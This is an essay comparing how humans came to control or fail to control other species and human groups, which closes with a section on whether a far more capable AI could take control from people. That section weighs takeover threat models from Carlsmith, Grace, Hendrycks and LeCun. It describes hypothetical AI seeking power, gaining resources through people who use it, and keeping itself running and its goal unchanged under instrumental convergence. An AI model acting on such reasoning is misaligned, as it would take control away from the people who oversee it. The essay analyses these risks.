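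Experiments have given conflicting results on whether large groups have an advantage. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's plane, perhaps because those who saw more had too many designs to remember. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups doing a computer task made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between their members did best. Reasoning ability also mattered, so culture did not replace individual intelligence.

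### Whether culture needed a better brain

Baboons live in groups and learn from one another, but they don't have cumulative culture. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses this puzzle under the question "Why not baboons?" and argues that learners also need the right inherited tendencies. If everyone copied the majority, a better arrowhead would never spread. People tend to copy those who are successful or admired, so a useful invention can spread.

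A comment on the forum post claims that people and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence and differ only in imitation. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are strong evidence against this. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. After nine months she had not learned to say a word. Another couple spent years teaching a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, and she learned to say about four words. Speech is a harsh test for apes because of their vocal anatomy and control, but chimpanzees taught sign language have not acquired anything close to a child's grammar either. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and it probably grew partly because better learners gained more from culture.

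Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, accepts that people are better at many mental tasks but says that chimpanzees have superior working memory. That claim relies heavily on one young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who remembered where numerals had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. He had practised extensively, and Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people who practised could match him. Vinding's main argument, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that the great increase in power came between early and modern humans, as language and technology accumulated, and not when the human and chimpanzee lines split.

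Another comment on the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who makes a similar point. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technology that made them much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Chimpanzees vary more genetically than people do, which gives him some support because it suggests that the ancestors of living people were not especially numerous for much of the past. But Chapman puts the change too late. People had reached Australia by sea at least 50,000 years ago and helped drive many of the largest mammals to extinction long before anyone farmed, and no chimpanzee population has come close to doing either.

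Chapman's argument is better supported for the last 12,000 years. The world's population rose from a few million to more than eight billion in that time, while human brains did not get larger. A newborn from the last ice age would probably learn to read as easily as a child born today.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived from Africa. Their brains were as large as ours or slightly larger, at around 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. They glued stone points to wooden handles with birch tar and twisted plant fibres into cord. About 176,000 years ago, a group broke off stalagmites and arranged the pieces in rings deep inside Bruniquel cave in France.

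Researchers have looked to brain shape and genes for evidence of a cognitive difference between Neanderthals and modern humans. Takanori Kochiyama and colleagues (2018) reconstructed Neanderthal brains from skulls and concluded that the cerebellum was smaller than in modern humans. Anneline Pinson and colleagues (2022) found that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1 produced more neurons in animals and laboratory tissue than the version Neanderthals had. Critics replied that some living people carry the older version. Neither study links the difference it found to a specific ability that Neanderthals lacked.

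The archaeological evidence has the opposite weakness, because a group may lack a tool for reasons other than ability. *Use it or lose it* describes a dispute over whether Neanderthals could make fire. Dennis Sandgathe and colleagues proposed that they collected it from wildfires, which would explain why campfires became scarce in cold periods, when lightning starts fewer fires. Andrew Sorensen replied that Neanderthals would still have come across wildfires in those periods. Rob Davis and colleagues (2025) have since reported evidence that people, probably early Neanderthals, made fire with iron pyrite in eastern England about 400,000 years ago. Later groups could have lost the skill, much as the Inughuit lost the kayak.

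Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed claims that Neanderthals were inferior to modern humans and found that the archaeological record did not support them. Some of the claims relied on comparisons with modern humans who lived much later and had inherited better technology. The two groups may have differed in some abilities, but nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent overall.

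There are four main explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance:

- **Competition.** Modern humans wanted the same game and shelter, and they may have had better weapons, warmer clothes or wider networks of allies. Axel Timmermann (2020) found that his computer simulation matched the timing only if modern humans were much better at using food resources. The simulation can't say whether that advantage came from intelligence, tools or cooperation.
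- **Small populations.** Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and some were heavily inbred. In simulations by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019), inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random changes in births and deaths could together end such populations within 10,000 years, without any modern humans. But Neanderthals had lived with those dangers for a very long time.
- **Climate.** Severe cold spells struck Europe at about the right time. Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages, though, so the cold alone is a weak explanation.
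- **Absorption.** Modern humans had children with Neanderthals, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa owe about 2 percent of their DNA to them. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) dated most of this mixing to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. If the two populations had simply merged, people today should have more Neanderthal DNA, unless the Neanderthals were a tiny minority or natural selection removed much of it.

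These explanations are compatible, and as with the mammoths, a small disadvantage would have been enough. If each generation was 2 percent smaller than the one before, perhaps because slightly more infants died, a population of 10,000 Neanderthals would shrink to fewer than 180 in about 5,000 years.

Earlier meetings between modern humans and Neanderthals make a decisive advantage in innate intelligence less likely. Modern humans lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals were living there some 40,000 years later. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2022) found signs that modern humans were in a French cave about 54,000 years ago, with Neanderthals there both before and after them. If modern humans always had better brains, they still took tens of thousands of years to displace Neanderthals.

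Neanderthals fit the hypothesis that danger is greatest when the intelligence gap is small, since they wanted much the same things as modern humans. But the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, whose brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, also disappeared about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans reached the region. Nobody knows whether modern humans were responsible, but if they were, the much larger gap in brain size did not protect it.

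### The Spanish in Mexico

One group can also gain power over another without any gap in innate intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. Two years later his side captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, often called the Aztecs. Cortés compared the city in size to Seville and Córdoba. There is no evidence that either people was innately more intelligent.

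The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, crossbows, guns and horses, none of which the Mexica had seen before. These came from cumulative culture in Europe, Asia and North Africa, and hardly any of the soldiers could have invented any of them. The weapons helped a few hundred men survive battles against far larger forces, but were not enough to win the war. In June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred of them. The Mexica also adapted quickly, fixing captured swords to long poles to use against horses.

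Cortés survived because the Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Mexica, sheltered his army and then joined its return to the Mexica capital. In the final siege, about 900 Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, many of whose leaders saw the war as their own. The attackers cut off the city's fresh water and used 13 Spanish-designed boats to control the lake.

Smallpox, which neither side understood or controlled, was one of the most powerful forces in the conquest. It reached central Mexico in 1520 with another Spanish expedition and killed the new Mexica ruler, Cuitláhuac, and a large share of the population, including many of Cortés's allies. Most of the Spaniards had probably caught it as children and were immune. Repeated epidemics over the next century reduced central Mexico's population by perhaps 80 to 90 percent, which made it much harder for former allies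 to resist Spanish rule.

Better technology did not guarantee control elsewhere in Mexico. The Chichimeca, mobile peoples of the northern deserts, fought the Spaniards for about forty years with bows and raids. The Spaniards ended that war around 1590 largely by giving them food, clothes and land.

### Whether power changes at thresholds

*Precedents for the unprecedented* argues that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent, and that a "smarter and better organized" newcomer usually takes over. But that phrase combines two advantages, and a group can have one without the other. The Spaniards had better technology, but no one has shown that they were more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and leopards but control neither.

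Vinding describes a qualitative divide like the forum post's, but places it at cumulative technology, a "zero-to-one" step that a species can take only once. The animal cases fit this fairly well, because intelligence doesn't reliably bring control among species that haven't taken the step. But the boundary is less sharp than Vinding suggests. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees in Zambia a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to solve it, 14 others learned the skill. This shows that chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent, though not that they can improve a technology over generations.

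Henrich's model suggests a different kind of threshold, one that determines the direction of change rather than the amount of power. A group slowly loses its skills if it is just below the critical size or copying ability, and slowly gains them if it is just above. Two such groups would look almost the same at first but could be very different after a thousand generations. This would explain how a modest change in the brain could matter enormously, and why people remained scarce for so long afterwards. The idea that power rises steadily with individual intelligence explains neither the long delay nor the growth of the last 12,000 years.

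Only the human line is known to have crossed this threshold, so nobody can tell which of its traits were essential. Elephants and killer whales also pass on learned behaviour, but a killer whale can't light a fire, however intelligent it is. Differences between groups that have crossed the threshold can still be decisive. Neanderthals improved their tools over many generations but still disappeared, and the Mexica lost their empire to people who had inherited different technology and a different history of disease.

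## What separates the cases people won from those they did not

People have eradicated the smallpox virus but have no prospect of eradicating the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, though neither has neurons. People also wiped out the mammoths without meaning to, and have failed to clear rats from cities despite trying. The table compares these and other cases. It sorts the intelligence gap into rough bands, since nothing finer would be reliable, and many of the other entries are approximate.

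| Case | Gap | Generation time | Population | Hiding places | Conflict with people | Use to people | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Widest | Under a day, in a cell | Over 10 million cases a year in 1967 | None: visible rash, no animal host | Kills people | None | Worldwide, about 10 years | Eradicated |
| Poliovirus | Widest | Hours, in a cell | Few cases, many unseen infections | Children who seem well | Paralyses children | None | Worldwide since 1988 | Nearly eradicated |
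| *S. aureus* | Widest | Under an hour at best | In perhaps a third of people's noses | Healthy carriers | Infects wounds and blood | Little | Constant | Persists, often resistant |
| Malaria mosquito | Very wide | About a month | Enormous | Pools across a continent | Spreads malaria | None | Over a century, short of money | Persists |
| Screwworm | Very wide | About three weeks | Fairly sparse | Wounds of wild animals | Kills livestock | None | Decades of sterile releases | Cleared from a continent, now back |
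| Most ants | Very wide | Often years per colony | 20 quadrillion | Underground | Slight | Indirect | Almost none | Ignored, some lose habitat |
| Honeybee | Very wide | A year or more per colony | 100 million hives | Few | Slight | Honey, pollination | Constant care | Farmed |
| Brown rat | Wide | A few months | Very large | Sewers, walls, burrows | Eats food, carries disease | Laboratory work | Constant but local | Persists, except on some islands |
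| Cattle | Wide | Several years | 1.5 billion | None | Slight | Milk, meat, leather | Constant care | Farmed |
| Wolf | Wide | About four years | 250,000 | Forests, mountains | Kills livestock | Little | Extermination, then protection | Lost much of its range, recovering in Europe |
| Moa | Wide | Probably a decade or so | Uncertain | Few | None | Meat | Ordinary hunting | Extinct |
| Mammoth | Wide | Probably about 25 years | Uncertain | Remote islands, for a time | Slight | Meat, hides, ivory | Ordinary hunting | Extinct |
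| Mountain gorilla | Smaller | About 20 years | Just over 1,000 | Two forests | Farmland | Tourism | Intensive protection | Recovering |
| Neanderthals | Unknown | Probably 25 to 30 years | Small | Few | Same game and shelter | Unknown | Unknown | Extinct, partly absorbed |

### The three hypotheses

Control neither grows nor shrinks steadily as the intelligence gap widens. People have gorillas in their power but not rats, mosquitoes or *S. aureus*, which are all less intelligent than gorillas. Yet people have eradicated smallpox and rinderpest, although viruses have no intelligence at all, and they manage honeybees much more closely than they manage wolves.

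The Neanderthals are the best support for the idea that danger is greatest when the intelligence gap is small, but nobody knows whether there was a gap between them and modern humans. Mountain gorillas and the moa, a giant flightless bird, are evidence against the idea. The gorillas are the closest living relatives of people in the table, yet their numbers are rising, while the moa is extinct.

Fourteen cases are too few for a statistical test of seven possible causes, and several explanations could fit them. The cases are also famous, mostly because something dramatic happened in them. But a random sample of fourteen species would consist mostly of creatures nobody has ever tried to control, since biologists have named about two million species, roughly half of them insects. Such a sample would suggest that people normally leave other species alone, and we would learn very little from it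 about what happens when people try to control them.

People are also the stronger party in every row except perhaps the last. The table therefore shows what happens to species that are less intelligent than people to varying degrees, but not what happens to people when they face something more intelligent. We could therefore mistake the effects of a human trait, such as a taste for meat, for a general effect of intelligence.

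### Small bodies and fast breeding

Less intelligent organisms tend to be small, numerous and quick to breed. As a rule of thumb, a mammal species 10,000 times heavier than another has generations about ten times as long and about a thousandth as many animals per square kilometre. If less intelligent organisms seem to resist control, it may be because they are small and breed quickly rather than because they are less intelligent.

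Breeding speed alone makes a large difference to how fast a population recovers. A population that loses 99 percent of its members needs about 6.6 doublings to return to its original size. *E. coli* in rich broth, doubling every twenty minutes, needs a little over two hours. Rats that double every three months need about twenty months. A gorilla population growing by 3.5 percent a year needs 134 years.

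Comparing rats with gorillas can't show that the wider gap protects the rat, because the rat also breeds many times faster. To test that, we need animals that breed slowly but aren't especially clever, such as the moa and Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow-moving grazer of North Pacific kelp. The wide gap didn't protect either species. Hunters exterminated the moa within about two centuries of reaching New Zealand, and the sea cow within 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741.

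Coyotes are the reverse case, since they are fairly intelligent and breed quickly. They can have pups at a year old, often six in a litter. US government agents have killed tens of thousands of them a year for decades, yet the species has spread across most of North America. Wolves are about as intelligent, but usually only one pair in a pack breeds, and similar campaigns removed them from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. The comparison isn't perfect, because wolves kill coyotes, so removing wolves helped coyotes spread.

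People cleared screwworms from most of a continent, but not malaria mosquitoes, for practical reasons. Screwworms are sparse, so factory-bred flies could outnumber them. The campaign could also push them back to a narrow strip of land and hold them there, and cattle-owning countries paid for it. Malaria mosquitoes are much more numerous, several species carry the disease, and they occupy a broad continent where governments have less to spend. Intelligence and generation time can't explain the different outcomes, because the two insects differ little in either. The screwworm's habit of mating only once can't explain them either, because most *Anopheles gambiae* females do the same.

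The clearest comparisons are within a single species, because the intelligence gap and the breeding rate stay the same. People have removed rats from many islands but not from cities, and *Anopheles gambiae* from Brazil but not from Africa. In each success they could reach nearly every animal and stop others from replacing those they killed. Those two conditions, and money that lasted until the job was done, explain the deliberate victories in the table better than the gap does. They don't explain the loss of the mammoth, which bred so slowly that hunters could wipe it out without planning to.

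However, brain size and breeding rate are partly linked. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites work by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found in 2016 that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction. Big brains take longer to grow, which means longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. On this account, intelligence slows a species' breeding and so makes it easier to wipe out. This seems to contradict the evidence from prehistoric mammal skulls, which shows that the survivors had larger brains. Both findings could be right, since bigger brains might help animals avoid hunters but also slow the replacement of those that are killed.

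### Running to stay in place

Fast breeding helps a species recover from losses, and it also helps the species adapt. The classic account of what follows when everyone adapts at once comes from the American biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1973 examined how long groups of organisms last in the fossil record. His data covered 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He found that within a given kind of organism, the chance of extinction hardly depended on how long a group had already existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes this as

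$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of species at the start, $N(t)$ is the number left after $t$ million years, and $\delta$ is the constant extinction rate. If $\delta$ is 0.1, half the species are gone after about 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder after another 6.9 million.

This is odd, because if adaptation makes species better at surviving, old lineages should be safer than new ones. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. Foxes and rabbits, for example, each make survival harder for the other by getting faster. He named the idea the Red Queen hypothesis after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

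Biologists now mostly use the name "Red Queen" for contests between particular species, such as a parasite and its host, and Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that this has drifted from Van Valen's concern with extinction. The narrower version has better evidence. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond mud. Parasites were better at infecting water fleas from their own layer than those from earlier or later ones, but their success against their contemporaries changed little over the years. Both had kept evolving, and neither had gained an advantage. Van Valen's claim that extinction rates are constant is more controversial. Solé notes that researchers soon questioned it, and that changes in climate and geology may matter more than rival species over long periods.

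### The rabbit and the fox

In 1979, Dawkins and Krebs proposed in *Arms races between and within species* that the side with more to lose in an evolutionary arms race evolves faster. They called this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that is caught leaves no more young, while a fox that misses a rabbit can still breed, so selection should improve rabbits faster than foxes. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* applies the same reasoning to disease, because a parasite that loses to its host usually dies, while a host that loses usually just has fewer offspring.

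The principle went without a formal test for decades. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built a model in which selection is stronger on the prey only if

$$b < (ap)^2 \, \frac{N_y}{N_x} \, \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

Here $b$ measures how sharply failed hunts raise a predator's risk of death, $a$ is the number of attacks each predator makes in a given time, and $p$ is the share that succeed. $N_y$ and $N_x$ are the numbers of predators and prey, and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_x$ are their death rates from other causes. If $a$ is 1, $p$ is one half and the two death rates are equal, then with ten prey per predator the rabbit keeps its advantage only if $b$ is below 0.025. With a hundred, $b$ must be below 0.0025, which means that foxes hardly suffer from going hungry. Prey usually far outnumber predators, and an individual rabbit may seldom meet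 a fox. Dawkins had already named this opposing effect the rare-enemy principle. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only when all else is equal, which it often isn't.

Both principles help explain some rows in the table. People are a rare enemy of most ants, so there is little reason to expect ants to evolve defences against them. People are a common and deadly enemy of mosquitoes wherever nets and sprays are widespread, and mosquitoes have quickly evolved resistance in those places.

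But strong selection is not enough. A gorilla's life is at stake when it meets a poacher, just as a mosquito's is when people try to kill it. The standard formula for the change in a trait in one generation is $R = h^2 S$, where $S$ is how far the successful parents differ from the average and $h^2$ is the share of that difference their offspring inherit. If $h^2$ and $S$ are the same in two species, one that breeds every three months will change 80 times as much in twenty years as one that takes twenty years to breed. A poacher can learn to set better snares in an afternoon, but gorillas would need many generations to evolve a defence against them.

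Short generations don't guarantee that a species wins. When McLean and colleagues simulated the evolution of running speed, the slower-breeding species sometimes ended up ahead.

The difference in stakes also has a loose, non-genetic parallel in human effort. The screwworm's survival in a region depends on the campaign against it, while for most taxpayers the campaign is one expense among many. People might become less vigilant after years without a case.

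### When slow evolution pays

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species help each other, the one that evolves faster is likely to get the smaller share of the benefits.

Their example, as University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) describes it, is the ants that guard certain caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary secretion. Each side can be generous, by doing much for little, or selfish. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the game with these payoffs to one player:

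| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Be generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Be selfish | 2 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish with a generous partner but generous with a selfish one, because two selfish partners get nothing. If a share $y$ of the partner species is generous, a generous individual gets $1 + 0.5y$ on average and a selfish one gets $2y$. These are equal when $y$ is two-thirds.

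If 40 percent of each species starts out generous, generous individuals do better in both species, so generosity spreads. The faster-evolving species becomes two-thirds generous first, and after that the slower species does better by being selfish. Eventually the fast species is entirely generous and gets 1, while the slow species is entirely selfish and gets 2. If both species start at 80 percent generous, the fast one turns selfish first and gets 2 instead.

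The slow species has the advantage because it wins when both species start below two-thirds, which is more common than both starting above it. If every combination is equally likely, both start below two-thirds in four cases out of nine and above it in only one. The remaining four cases favour each side equally often, whatever their speeds. A species that evolves very slowly therefore wins from almost two-thirds of the starting points. In a book chapter on the same model, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare it to a negotiator who can't make concessions, which leaves the other side to make them.

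The result is easily reversed. When Gokhale and Traulsen let 20 individuals interact at once, the balance point fell from 67 percent generous to about 6 percent. Almost all starting points then lay above it, and the faster species usually won. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards for cooperation or unequal numbers of partners could also reverse the outcome.

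A more basic difficulty is that species can evolve slowly for different reasons. Veller, Hayward and colleagues separated these reasons in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (2017). They found that over the long run, with rare mutations, generation time and mutation rate did not affect which species gained from a partnership. Evolving slowly helped mainly when it resulted from weak selection, as when one partner has less at stake. In hostile relationships, they found that evolving faster helped, whatever the reason for the speed.

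Evidence from real partnerships is thin. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* (Rubin and Moreau, 2016) compared three ant species that depend on plant partners with four relatives that don't, and found faster genetic change in the dependent species. Bergstrom and Lachmann predict which partner gains more, not that partners will evolve more slowly, so this finding doesn't refute them. Bergstrom said he didn't expect natural selection to favour slow evolution.

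People benefit more from farming than their cattle do because farmers set the terms. People also evolve much more slowly than cattle, which fits the model, but bargaining between genes isn't needed to explain the outcome.

### Rivals and similar minds

Darwin argued that the struggle for existence is fiercest between members of the same species, because they live in the same places and need the same food. The small-gap hypothesis extends this argument to species with similar minds.

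The ecological principle behind it is competitive exclusion, which holds that two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources can't coexist indefinitely. The usual model, from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, is

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1 \left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha_{12} N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

with a matching equation for species 2. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the two populations, $r_1$ is how fast species 1 grows when there is plenty of room, and $K_1$ is the number its surroundings can support if it lives alone. The overlap is in $\alpha_{12}$, the amount of species 1's resources that each member of species 2 uses up, compared with a member of species 1.

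Suppose the surroundings can support 1,000 members of species 1 or 1,020 of species 2. If each $\alpha$ is 0.5, both species survive in similar numbers, at about 653 and 693. If each $\alpha$ is 1, meaning the two species need exactly the same things, species 2's 2 percent advantage is enough to make species 1 die out.

The equation has no term for intelligence. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated exclusion in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms with no neurons. When he grew two species together on the same food, one of them died out. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

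Competition can also be strong across a wide gap. In the Arizona desert, ants and rodents eat many of the same seeds, although a rodent has hundreds of times as many neurons as an ant. James Brown and Diane Davidson reported in 1977 that removing the rodents from fenced plots raised the number of ant colonies by about 70 percent, and removing the ants raised the number of rodents by about 20 percent.

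Species of similar intelligence can live side by side. Chimpanzees and gorillas have fed peacefully in the same tree. Killer whales have large brains and complex social lives, and people mostly leave them alone because the two seldom want the same thing. But when killer whales were wrecking Iceland's fishing nets in the 1950s, Iceland had the US Navy attack them.

So overlap in resources explains the danger better than similarity of mind. The two tend to go together because close relatives often have similar bodies, diets and brains, as Neanderthals and modern humans did. But people can use an unusually wide range of resources. They want land for crops, roads and houses almost everywhere, which brings them into conflict with forest ants as well as apes.

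The hypothesis also includes a temptation to strike first, which doesn't depend on resources. No case in the table clearly shows this temptation. The Neanderthals are the only possible example, but we can't tell from the archaeological record what either side feared.

### Whether intelligence helps a species last

All of these comparisons assume that intelligence has been good for people. Klotz, a researcher in Stuttgart, disputes this as part of an argument for caution about building artificial general intelligence. He judges success by how long a lineage lasts, because measures such as technology favour the species that chose them. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000.

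Klotz then looks at mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Klotz adds that people have invented several ways of destroying themselves, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and argues that no survival strategy except intelligence endangers the species that relies on it in this way.

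The comparison of ages is weaker than it looks because it sets one species against whole groups. The horseshoe crabs alive today are not the same species that lived 450 million years ago, and mammals as a group have also lasted about 200 million years. Klotz acknowledges that the comparison is also biased because it includes only the ancient lineages that happened to survive. Many others without much intelligence have vanished.

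Other organisms can also endanger themselves. Solé mentions parasites that evolve in ways that drive their hosts to extinction, which kills any parasite that can't live elsewhere. The mass extinctions are evidence only about small differences in intelligence, between animals that could not have known an asteroid was coming. People can find asteroids years ahead, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Klotz grants that intelligence might prevent an extinction, but replies that so far it has produced new dangers faster than people have learned to manage them. That worry is reasonable, but the 300,000 years that humans have existed are too short a record to settle it.

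A species can also last a long time without having control. Horseshoe crabs survived several mass extinctions without any general intelligence, and people now catch hundreds of thousands of them a year for their blood, which drug companies use to test injections for bacterial contamination.

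## Whether a much more capable AI would gain control over people

In nearly all the animal cases, people were the more intelligent party. The gorilla problem puts them on the other side. The claim that people would then lose control to a much more capable AI rests on four premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. Its greater capability will give it power.
3. It will have reason to take what people need.
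4. People will not be able to hold out against it as bacteria hold out against people.

The conclusion of an argument like this can be much less likely than any of its premises. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 6 percent. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six narrower premises in this way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI permanently disempowers people. He put that chance at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent in May 2022, and he calls the estimate "highly-unstable".

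### How large the gap could be

In late 2026, AI is far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others. The best systems solve mathematics problems that very few people can solve, and write working software in minutes. They are less dependable on long projects whose results are hard to check, and robots are still clumsy at ordinary jobs such as tidying a kitchen.

No benchmark, or standard set of test problems, can turn this mixture into a measure of a gap like the one between gorillas and people. Benchmarks contain tasks that matter to people, so gorillas and honeybees would both score zero on almost all of them. If a system improves from 50 to 90 percent, it solves more of those problems, but the score doesn't show how many other kinds of environment it could cope with. Once several systems score close to 100 percent, the benchmark can't be used to rank them.

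The case for a very large future gap rests mostly on hardware. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about two billion times. Signals also travel roughly a million times faster through optical cables than along nerves. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, assumes that AI could therefore think a million times faster than people. At that speed, a one-second pause in a conversation would give it the equivalent of 11 days of thinking time.

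Clock speed greatly exaggerates how much faster computers are than brains. Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with hundreds of units to imitate one simulated neuron, so one clock cycle does much less computation than one firing of a neuron. Today's language models write perhaps a hundred times faster than a person types, which is a large advantage but far less than a millionfold one.

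Hendrycks also expects AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability, as it did in the board game Go. AI took much longer to do this in chess. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, dates amateur-level chess programs to the 1950s, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

Grace adds that some tasks leave little room above human level. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors grow too fast. Tasks limited mainly by thinking time leave far more room. She also argues that AI should be compared with people who have their own AI tools, which could keep the gap narrow for a while even as AI improves. A large gap still seems likely in the end, but it could be much larger in designing software than in predicting the course of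 a war.

### From capability to power

Carlsmith's case for caution starts from what people have done to the planet, such as building Tokyo and digging Bingham Canyon, an enormous open-pit copper mine in Utah. People could do this because they plan, learn and cooperate better than other animals, and he thinks they would be "playing with fire" if they created agents much better at these things than they are. He doesn't claim that the fate of chimpanzees proves this, partly because people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

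Grace objects that people get their power from cumulative culture and cooperation on a vast scale, not from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and an AI somewhat cleverer than him would not have finished the work in an afternoon.

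This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could take over the world, but it is weaker against many systems working together. Developers train their models on a large part of what people have written, so the models start with much of the knowledge that the Stone Age genius lacked. Copies of a model can also divide up a project and share what they learn, in which case the Manhattan Project's staff would be competing with a hundred thousand copies. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating.

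Even a hundred thousand copies of an AI would need things that thinking alone can't supply. Carlsmith lists computing power, money, laboratories, factories and workers, and notes that a computer chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such projects are also hard to hide. Experiments also take time. AI can propose millions of new antibiotics, but researchers running a trial still have to wait for patients to recover. An AI that seeks power may therefore fail to get it, especially if its opponents have capable AI systems too.

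Other advantages, such as money, allies and trust, can also offset greater intelligence. Grace roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. AI systems can't own property or vote, the money they earn goes to their owners, and people have good reason to distrust them.

The income figures are weak evidence, because they compare people with other people, and the gap between people and an AI might be far wider. Grace answers that human abilities already vary a great deal, at least in chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart. But a gap that large is decisive in chess, since under the standard rating formula the weaker player could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Chess players start with equal pieces, however, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club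 player, so how much greater intelligence helps depends on how unequal the other resources are.

People might supply the missing resources. Carlsmith imagines scientists creating chimpanzees more intelligent than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees solve problems in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, but they can design vaccines, plan winning election campaigns and make their users rich. People would find it hard to refuse their help during a pandemic, and anyone who did refuse might lose to a rival who accepted. The chimpanzees would gain influence over the outside world without leaving the laboratory. This largely answers the objection about resources, because companies and governments build AI to give it useful work.

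Grace's last objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations, which have goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can. Corporations cause plenty of harm, but other organised groups of people mostly keep it in check. Carlsmith points out that corporations consist of people, which limits their abilities and ties them to human values. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, while an organisation made up entirely of AI systems might have no members willing to do these things.

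### Whether an AI would want what people need

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected AI to surpass people in every domain but thought people would stay in charge. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes him as saying that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He notes that the cleverest person in a company is not automatically the boss. He proposes designing AI to be like a brilliant employee who has no wish to take over.

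LeCun is right that intelligence need not bring a desire to dominate, but an agent can take control without one. Someone who poisons the ants in their kitchen has no urge to rule ants. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more by staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Russell's slogan for it is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which criticises the idea.

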